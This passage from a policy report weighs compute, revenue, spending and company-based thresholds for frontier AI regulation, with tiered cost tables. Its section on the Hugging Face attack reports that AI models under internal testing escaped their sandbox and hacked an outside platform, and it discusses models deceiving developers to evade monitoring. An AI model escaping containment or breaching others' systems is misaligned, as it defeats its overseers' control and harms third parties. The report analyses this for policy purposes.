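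Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on which compute is counted. SB 53 includes later training stages and the compute used for any earlier model the developer built on. A model with 7 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning has a total of 1.1 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold even though its pre-training alone is well below it. McCandlish's claim is strongest if he counted compute as the law does.

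His disclosure also makes Sacks's comparison less useful. If leading models use 10^27 operations and capable Claude models use less than a tenth of that, developers with very different amounts of compute are competing in the same market. The same reasoning should worry Anthropic, because at the rates of algorithmic progress above, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in about one and a half to four years. Anthropic's own threshold would then no longer cover some models as capable as those the company now wants to cover.

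When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it called the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. It also praised the bill for exempting startups and smaller companies, which it considered less likely to build powerful models.

The California Legislature also acknowledged the risk in *California SB 53* (2025), which finds that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

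### The Hugging Face attack

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. They reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for download. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the attack even though no rule required it to.

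Accounts differ on why SB 53 did not apply. Some blame the threshold of 10^26 and others the law's definition of a reportable incident. The definition is enough to explain it. As passed by the California Legislature, SB 53 treats four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
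- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

No deaths or injuries were reported in the Hugging Face attack, and a break-in at one company is far less harmful than what SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The fourth category comes closest, since the models got past OpenAI's controls. But escaping a sandbox through a technical flaw is not necessarily deception, and the law also requires evidence of increased catastrophic risk. An official could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had nothing to report, even if both models were trained with far more than 10^26 operations.

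The state's explanation fits this reading. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI's proposed remedy also fits it. In August, the company asked the state to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Its definition of these incidents would cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. Constantin's account of the request mentions no change to the compute threshold.

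A threshold of 10^25 would therefore not have made the attack reportable in California. The attack is good evidence that SB 53 misses serious incidents, but it does not show that 10^26 is too high. The threshold can also exclude incidents, because the incident definition refers to frontier models. If lawmakers widened the definition but left the threshold at 10^26, a break-in by a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would still not be reportable.

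Anthropic's draft could have repeated California's mistake at a lower compute threshold. Cimino said the draft's risk thresholds came directly from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI policy, thinks they are too high and cites Hugging Face as an example. But the draft has separate provisions on containment failures, which Hashim counts among its improvements on the FRONTIER Act, the main rival bill in Congress.

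Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom had been wrong to veto Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required safety testing, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. It might have led OpenAI to find the weakness sooner, but that is impossible to know because OpenAI was already testing the models when they escaped.

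### California's November recommendations

On 18 September, Newsom ordered a review of California's AI laws. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists the review's subjects as mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting. The state published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November.

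On scope, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) mainly recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Companies would also undergo independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. The state would expand incident reporting and could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. It could also limit the use of AI to design its successors.

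The wider incident reporting addresses the gap the Hugging Face attack exposed, and testing during training would cover models before release. According to the announcement, these changes follow dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

Baseline standards for "all AI companies" would apply below every compute threshold now in law. Taken literally, they would bind a two-person firm that sells a model for sorting invoices, whereas REACH begins at one tonne. Whether this is excessive depends on what the baseline contains. A duty to report if a model breaks into someone else's computer requires almost no work until it happens, so it could sensibly apply to everyone. An independent safety test before each release would be expensive for a small firm. Elsewhere, the announcement refers to independent oversight for "powerful"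 models, so the state may intend to divide the duties along these lines, but lawmakers would still have to define "powerful".

Any change will also take time. California bills usually take effect the following January, and a faster route requires a two-thirds vote or some other special procedure, as Moses explains. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law leaves that to the Legislature.

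### Revenue tests

Lawmakers can narrow a law's coverage without changing its compute threshold. LawAI, a research institute, told California in 2025 that compute is an excellent first filter but works best alongside exemptions, different tiers of duties and more than one definition of who is covered. It suggested judging each definition by how closely it matches risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is and how easily it can be changed.

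Revenue is a clear measure because companies already calculate it for their accounts, and it is a fair guide to whether they can pay for safety work. SB 53's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million during drafting. A developer with $300 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have faced the heavier duties under the first figure but now owes only the short report and incident reports. The Legislature amended the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to a later California Assembly analysis.

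Revenue is a poor guide to danger. A revenue test misses a new lab that raises billions of dollars from investors and trains a leading model before it sells anything. It also misses a developer that earns little because it gives its model away, even if millions of people use it. And it can catch a large manufacturer whose single AI model is of little concern, unless the law counts only AI revenue, as Anthropic proposes. But companies then have to decide how much of their revenue comes from AI. If a software firm adds a chatbot to a $30 subscription without changing the price, it can defend counting any amount from nothing to the full $30 as AI revenue.

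### Spending tests

A spending test covers well-funded labs that have no customers. It is also hard to avoid without doing less research, though companies can dispute which salaries and computers count as AI research.

The weakness of a spending test is that a fixed amount of money buys more computing every year. By the earlier estimates, the computing for a run of 10^27 operations costs about $420 million at late-2026 prices. A developer that spent $900 million a year on AI research and earned $100 million could pay for such a run and still be exempt under Anthropic's tests, although staff and experiments would make the budget tight. After three more years of hardware progress, the same run would cost about $127 million, and $900 million would pay for seven.

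As computing gets cheaper, a compute threshold covers companies with smaller budgets, while a spending test exempts companies with increasingly large models. If a law uses both, the spending test will protect small developers from an outdated compute threshold for some years, but eventually it may exempt developers whose models are as capable as today's leading models.

### Lighter duties for small developers

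SB 53 gives small frontier developers fewer duties than large ones but does not exempt them. A company with $5 million in revenue must still report critical incidents to the state and tell the public that its model exists. Anthropic's financial thresholds would exempt any company below them, so it would not have to disclose anything.

Lighter duties work well for harms that a developer can notice and report, but they are less useful against a danger that only a demanding test would reveal, such as a model's ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen.

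Capability tests could fill that gap. LawAI considers them a particularly promising complement to compute, and JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists benchmark scores among other ways to decide which models to regulate. A small developer might run one inexpensive test for dangerous biological knowledge and face further duties only if the model did well. Somebody else would have to check that the developer had made a proper effort.

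### Regulation by company

A more thorough change would be to base regulation on the company and make compute secondary. Dean Ball, an early critic of compute thresholds, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They would apply frontier AI rules based on a company's characteristics, such as its total yearly spending on AI research or on compute. The rules would often cover the company's procedures and activities rather than any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan still see a smaller role for rules about models and their uses.

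Under this approach, a company that spends $3 billion a year on AI research would be covered whether it trained one model with 10^27 operations or a hundred with 10^25 each. It would gain nothing by stopping a run just below a compute threshold. No one would need to decide whether a modified model was new, or add up the operations from several stages of training.

Regulating by company also suits dangers that arise before release. The models that attacked Hugging Face were inside OpenAI, so a law about released products would not cover them. A law about the company could set rules for its sandboxes, security and internal use of AI, whichever model it was testing. SB 53 already does some of this by requiring large frontier developers to describe how they manage internal risks.

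The approach misses capable models from organisations that spend little. A small team might download a powerful model, remove its safeguards and publish the result for a few thousand dollars. A developer could train a cheap model on the output of an expensive one. A company could also avoid the trigger by splitting into several smaller ones, unless the law adds their spending together, as SB 53 does with affiliates' revenue. Because the trigger is usually an amount of money, it drifts like any other spending test.

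A proposed California ballot measure would have taken a similar approach. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), it would have created a state AI safety commission with authority over "frontier AI companies", defined partly by whether they did substantial AI research in the state and partly by their scale.

### A treaty limit of 10^24

The lowest threshold in the debate comes from people who want to stop the development of more powerful AI. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and allow those between 10^22 and 10^24 only under monitoring.

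The researchers chose such a low limit because they regard superintelligence as a threat to human survival and nobody knows how much compute it would take. They also expect better methods to get more out of each operation, so they would restrict research into those methods as well as the size of training runs. The limit is a thousandth of 10^27 operations. At the rates of algorithmic progress cited above, developers would need roughly four to twelve years to close that gap if the research continued.

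At the chip speed used in the earlier estimates, about 320 Nvidia H100s could perform 10^24 operations in three months. Enforcement would be demanding because governments would have to find every installation of that size, which is small by the industry's standards. The draft would therefore require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which would need about five years to reach the limit.

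The proposal would affect developers very differently from registration. The 8-billion-parameter model used as an example throughout this report, at 7.2 × 10^23 operations, would be allowed under monitoring. A harmless translation model at 2 × 10^24 would be illegal to train, whereas under a registration law its developer would only have to file some documents. The researchers accept that loss because they think the alternative could be human extinction. Someone who doubts that danger could still favour registration at 10^24 if the duties were light, while someone who believes in it would find registration inadequate at any threshold.

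## A REACH-style schedule for training runs, worked through

Suppose that 260 developers sell AI models in one market. Of these, 200 used between 10^23 and 10^24 operations to train their largest model, 40 used 10^24 to 10^25, 15 used 10^25 to 10^26, and 5 used more than 10^26. These numbers are hypothetical but close to what is known of the real market, which had 12 developers above 10^25 in mid-2025, compared with 20 here. Some of the 200 developers in the lowest group may have very small models, since BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) equates 10^23 operations with training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data.

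To keep the arithmetic simple, each developer releases one model a year and pays for compliance each time, and a euro is worth a dollar.

### Three designs

| Design | Yearly duty per developer | Developers bound | Total cost | Share paid by the smallest 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low floor: one threshold at 10^23 | €1 million | 260 | €260 million | 77% |
| High threshold: one threshold at 10^26 | €5 million | 5 | €25 million | None |
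| Four tiers, starting at 10^23, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 | €20,000, €100,000, €1 million and €5 million | 260 | €48 million | 8% |

In the four-tier design, developers in the lowest tier spend €20,000 on a description of the model. In the second tier, they spend €100,000 and add a few automated tests. The third tier costs €1 million and includes a full evaluation for dangerous abilities. The top tier adds outside evaluators and protection against theft.

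The four tiers cost less than a fifth as much as the low floor, mainly because 240 developers skip the full evaluation and together pay €8 million instead of €240 million. The five largest developers pay more under the tiers, €25 million instead of €5 million. A single duty cheap enough to impose on every developer would probably be too light for the largest ones.

### Published cost estimates

The closest published check on these costs is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. It estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's proposed rules for general-purpose models, the strictest version then under negotiation. The estimate assumes five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, outside experts at $3,000 a day, and a second outside evaluation for models that fail the first.

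| Training compute | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million |

About €1 million is therefore a reasonable assumption for the cost of a full evaluation. The €5 million top tier would have to require much more than the Parliament's text did. The estimates also rise by only 70 percent while compute rises a hundredfold, so identical duties cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, and a law can reduce the burden on small developers only by requiring less of them.

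The Future Society called these costs negligible, at 1.34 percent of investment for a model trained with 10^24 operations and 0.07 percent at 10^26. But the investment figure assumes that the developer buys its chips outright and spends €41 million a year on staff, a number derived from OpenAI's payroll. A ten-person company might spend €2 million on salaries and rent the computing for about €420,000, in which case the same €0.82 million would add about a third to its costs. The Future Society was also arguing for stricter rules at 10^24, which gave it a reason to present the burden as small.

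The €20,000 bottom tier is harder to defend. The European Commission's impact assessment, which The Future Society cites, put technical documentation at €20,000 to €30,000 for a high-risk AI system, the AI Act's category for uses such as hiring. A standard form helps keep that cost down, and the EU's code of practice includes one for documenting models, according to the think tank interface. But the same assessment put a quality management system, written procedures for ensuring and recording compliance, at about €330,000. If the bottom tier required both, at the combined €360,000 in the table above, the smallest 200 would pay €72 million instead of €4 million, or 62 percent of a new total of €116 million. They would pay half of the total once the bottom tier's cost reached €220,000.

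Other cost estimates for high-risk systems are roughly similar. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Germany's Federal Statistical Office expected initial costs of about $600,000, then $100,000 a year. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites a Commission estimate of 6 to 10 percent of investment. These figures concern products in sensitive uses, so they are only a loose guide to the cost of rules for models.

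The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have required quarterly notices from companies training models above 10^26 operations or running very large computing clusters. It expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and estimated their combined burden at 5,000 hours a year. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) divided this among 15 companies to get 333 hours each. At $100 an hour, reporting alone might cost each company about $33,000 a year, not far above the hypothetical bottom tier.

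Three trade groups told the department that 5,000 hours was much too low. The head of a payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, at least 17 times as much. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours as if they were compliance officers, and got 280, 380 and 1,140. This is weak evidence, but many official estimates are weak too. A 2018 review by Congress's audit office found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. The rule depended on the 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked, so we can't check any of these estimates against companies' records.

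### Published tiers

Few proposals have as many compute tiers as REACH has tonnage bands. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) comes closest, with three tiers that use training compute as a proxy for how general a model's abilities are. The full set of requirements would have applied to about 10 providers, a smaller set to about 14, and the fewest to more than 400 companies offering generative AI systems. Six of the 14 also had models in the top tier. The hypothetical population has a similarly wide base but more developers in the middle, where duties are hardest to set.

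*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) places a threshold of 10^26 operations above the leading models of the time, 10^25 level with them and 10^24 below them. It describes the lowest threshold as the most cautious but warns that it could create unnecessary burdens. If leading models now use about 10^27 operations, all three thresholds are below them.

Proposals for international agreements usually combine a threshold for supervision with a limit on the size of training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers. Two would license or monitor training above 10^25 operations and prohibit it above 10^27. In the hypothetical population, these two would supervise 20 developers and stop only those among the top five that went past 10^27. Another would prohibit training above 10^25, which would stop all 20. The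 draft treaty with a limit of 10^24 would stop 60 developers from repeating their largest runs and monitor the other 200.

### Deadlines, largest first

Suppose the four tiers take effect one year at a time, starting at the top. The right-hand columns show the results if every developer's largest run is ten times as large in year 3 as in year 1. That is equivalent to growth of a little over threefold a year, though for simplicity the whole increase comes at the start of year 3. These columns also include 1,000 newcomers to the bottom tier, which previously used fewer than 10^23 operations.

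| Year | Tier that becomes bound | Bound, no growth | Cost, no growth | Bound, with growth | Cost, with growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 10^26 | 5 | €25 million | 5 | €25 million |
| 2 | 10^25–10^26 | 20 | €40 million | 20 | €40 million |
| 3 | 10^24–10^25 | 60 | €44 million | 260 | €160 million |
| 4 | 10^23–10^24 | 260 | €48 million | 1,260 | €180 million |

Without growth, the phase-in saves developers €35 million over four years compared with starting all four tiers at once. The 200 smallest developers save only €12 million of that, or €60,000 each, while the regulator waits three years to learn who they are and what they have built. The lowest tier's duty is so light that delaying it is hardly worthwhile. Under the low floor, a three-year delay would save each small developer €3 million, and the case for it would be much stronger.

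As they grow, the smallest developers move into a tier whose deadline is in year 3, so they lose their last year of delay. A law could prevent this by setting each developer's deadline based on its size on the first day. REACH instead applied the earlier deadline to any company that reached a higher tonnage in the meantime.

### When every developer moves up a tier

After the growth, the original 260 developers pay €160 million in total, more than three times as much as before, even though the law is the same. The 200 smallest pay €20 million between them, the next 40 pay €40 million, and the 20 in the top tier pay €100 million. More than half of the increase comes from the 15 developers that joined the top tier.

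The 1,000 newcomers add €20 million to the cost of the four tiers. Under the low floor, they would add €1 billion, bringing the total to €1.26 billion. Under a high threshold, the number of regulated developers rises from 5 to 20, and the cost rises from €25 million to €100 million.

These increases may be justified. The 40 developers that now need a full evaluation have models that are as large as those the law was written to evaluate, and probably more capable because training methods have improved. But a government that had planned for €48 million of private spending would face complaints.

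### Thresholds that rise with the largest runs

If all four thresholds rise tenfold along with the training runs, every developer stays in its original tier. The cost remains €48 million, and the newcomers stay below the floor. The saving comes from exempting models that would once have required examination. The 40 developers now training at 10^25 to 10^26 operations must run €100,000 of light tests, whereas two years earlier 15 developers with models of that size had to undergo a full evaluation.

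A regulator could raise the thresholds half as fast, by a factor of about three instead of ten. If developers are spread evenly within each tier on a logarithmic scale, the cost would be €104 million, midway between the two results.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* suggests that regulators test the models above a threshold and raise it only if none proves dangerous. Passing such tests is a better reason to raise a threshold than the size of other companies' models, but a small group of models gives limited evidence. Even if the tests never miss a dangerous model, 15 passes would show with 95 percent confidence only that at most 18 percent of similar models are dangerous. The results may be less informative still if the developers used similar methods and data.

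Who can change a threshold also matters. New York gave its regulators power to make detailed rules, whereas California relies on recommendations to the Legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The Commerce Department's proposal would have let officials update the technical conditions, and they expected these updates to limit how many more companies the rule covered.

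### A developer just below a threshold

A developer deciding whether to cross a threshold compares the added duty with the cost of the run. The computing costs below are the late-2026 estimates given earlier.

| Threshold | Added yearly duty | Computing for a run of that size | Duty as a share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low floor, 10^23 | €1 million | €42,000 | 2,400% |
| Four tiers, 10^23 | €20,000 | €42,000 | 48% |
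| Four tiers, 10^24 | €80,000 | €420,000 | 19% |
| Four tiers, 10^25 | €900,000 | €4.2 million | 21% |
| Four tiers, 10^26 | €4 million | €42 million | 10% |
| High threshold, 10^26 | €5 million | €42 million | 12% |

Under the low floor, almost any developer planning a run slightly above 10^23 would shrink it. If the 200 smallest runs are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, about 19 are within 25 percent of the floor and could get below it by cutting training compute by a fifth or less. Their developers would lose little performance and save €1 million per run. Under the four tiers, they would save only €20,000 per run, and some would not shrink their runs.

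Developers would still be tempted to stop short at the higher thresholds. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations could stop at 10^25, saving €900,000 in duties and about €840,000 in computing. Only one or two of the 15 developers in that tier would be close enough to the threshold to do this without giving up much compute, but their models are among those the regulator most wants to examine.

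Some developers might instead report a lower number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to verify reported training compute. California's penalties go up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, and New York's reach $3 million for repeat violations. If a court treated a false total as a single violation, the maximum fine in California would be a quarter of what the developer saves in one year by hiding a run above 10^26. Losing customers' trust might deter the developer more than the fine.

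The Commerce Department's proposal accounted for companies that hover around a threshold. A company that reported once and then dropped below the threshold would have had to file seven more quarterly notices confirming that it had nothing to report. The notices would have taken little work and kept the company on the government's list for almost two more years.

Staying below a threshold may not protect a developer in court either. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that judges could treat heavy use of compute as a sign that harm was foreseeable, even where no threshold applies.

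### A small developer with a dangerous model

A hypothetical twelve-person company trains a model on the output of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The run takes 8 × 10^23 operations, and the model turns out to be very good at breaking into computer networks.

The low floor would require a full evaluation, which would probably reveal the danger if the company could afford it. The high threshold would require nothing. The four tiers would require a written description, due in year 4, but the company may have replaced the model by then. If the thresholds rise tenfold, a later model of the same size would fall below the new floor of 10^24 and would not need even the description.

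An inexpensive screening test could act as a hazard override. Suppose all 240 developers below 10^25 FLOP must each run a €10,000 test. Three of their models are dangerous, and the test flags all three along with nine harmless ones. Ten of the 12 flagged models are in the bottom tier and two are in the next tier up. The developers of all 12 must then carry out the €1 million evaluation.

The screening costs €2.4 million and the follow-up €11.6 million, which brings the total to €62 million. The added €14 million works out to €4.7 million for each dangerous model found. Giving all 240 the full evaluation would cost €232 million more than the tiers alone, or €77 million for each dangerous model found. These figures depend on the screening test catching the dangerous models, because any that pass it return to the lightest tier.

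The override also raises the share paid by the smallest 200 from 8 percent to about a quarter, and paying €1 million could bankrupt a twelve-person company. A public fund of about €12 million a year could pay for the follow-up evaluations. The screening would have to start in year 1, much as REACH set an early deadline for carcinogens, because it would find little of use if it were delayed until the bottom tier's deadline.

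Lawmakers have tried other ways to cover such models. One version of New York's RAISE Act, described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. It covered other models only if they exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. At late-2026 prices, $5 million buys about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so the twelve-person company would still have been exempt. An earlier version of California's SB 53 included foundation models below the compute threshold, but the Legislature removed them, according to the California Assembly.

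Transformer favours a clause covering any model whose abilities match those of models above the threshold, but calls it "a bit of a fudge". Developers can't know whether the clause covers a model without testing it, so the clause would in practice require something like the screening test. The Future of Life Institute would drop compute as the main criterion and assign systems to tiers by the kinds of ability they combine. Systems in higher tiers would need an approved safety plan before training and a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe) before release.

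None of these designs counts the computing that customers use to run a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing threshold regime it compared is based on training alone. If the company's model became dangerous only when it worked on a problem for hours, a short screening test could also miss the danger.

### How many officials each design needs

Suppose a regulator spends half a day on a bottom-tier file, 2 days on a file from the next tier, 20 days on a full evaluation and 100 days on a top-tier developer. Where the law requires a screening test, checking each result takes another half day. An official works 200 days a year.

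| Design | Staff at the start | Staff after tenfold growth, with 1,000 newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Low floor | 26 | 126 |
| High threshold | 2.5 | 10 |
| Four tiers, fixed | 5 | 19 |
| Four tiers, rising tenfold | 5 | 5 |
| Four tiers, fixed, with screening | 7 | 28 |

In the four-tier design, the 200 smallest developers submit 77 percent of the files but account for only a tenth of the work, so delaying their deadline saves the regulator little effort. The five largest developers account for half of the work, and their files are due in the first year, so the regulator needs its most experienced evaluators at the start.

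After the growth, screening takes a lot of work because 1,200 developers are below 10^25. If the test still flags 5 percent of them, 60 need a full evaluation. A test with fewer false alarms would reduce the regulator's work more than a simpler registration form would.

Thresholds that rise with the largest runs keep the average workload steady but do not make it predictable. Kumar and Manning forecast, with 90 percent confidence, that 6 to 35 new models a year will fall within a factor of ten of the largest run. At 100 days of work per model, an agency would need from 3 to about 18 officials. If it hired for the middle of that range, it could fall well behind in a busy year.

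Under the Commerce Department's procedure, developers would first have sent only an email announcing planned activity. Officials would then have sent detailed questions, with 30 days for the answers, 14 for corrections and 7 for clarifications. A regulator could use a similar procedure for the lower tiers and question only the developers whose notices raise concerns.

Governments have little evidence of the real workload. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 called the cost of enforcing the whistleblower protections unknown but potentially significant. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists choices California makes as it begins to apply the law, including which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports.

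### Changing the assumptions

| Assumption changed | Low floor: total | Share paid by the smallest group | Four tiers: total | Share paid by the smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €260 million | 77% | €48 million | 8% |
| 50 developers in the smallest group | €110 million | 45% | €45 million | 2% |
| 1,000 developers in the smallest group | €1.06 billion | 94% | €64 million | 31% |
| Full evaluations at The Future Society's estimates | €201 million | 73% | €30 million | 13% |
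| Bottom-tier duty of €360,000 | €260 million | 77% | €116 million | 62% |

The fourth row extends the estimates down to 10^23 operations, at about €730,000 per developer, and applies them to the top two tiers of the four-tier design.

The four tiers cost less than the low floor in every row, but this is almost guaranteed because they give most developers lighter duties. It is less certain that they protect small developers. The smallest group's share depends on how many developers are in it and, even more, on whether the bottom tier's duty stays light. If lawmakers add one more procedure for everyone, they can undo most of the benefit without changing a threshold.

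The rise in costs under fixed thresholds depends much less on these numbers. With The Future Society's estimates, the total still roughly triples when every developer moves up, from €30 million to about €88 million. The original total of €48 million rises to €108 million if only the 20 largest developers grow, and to €100 million if only the other 240 do.

The low cost of the high threshold does not last. After a second tenfold increase in every developer's training runs, 60 developers are above 10^26, and after a third, all 260 are. At a little over threefold growth a year, the three increases take six years. The duties then cost €1.3 billion a year in total, five times the original cost of the low floor, unless lawmakers raise the threshold or reduce the duties. Small developers may not keep pace with the largest ones for that long, but even with only the 60 developers above the threshold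 after four years, the duties would cost €300 million a year.
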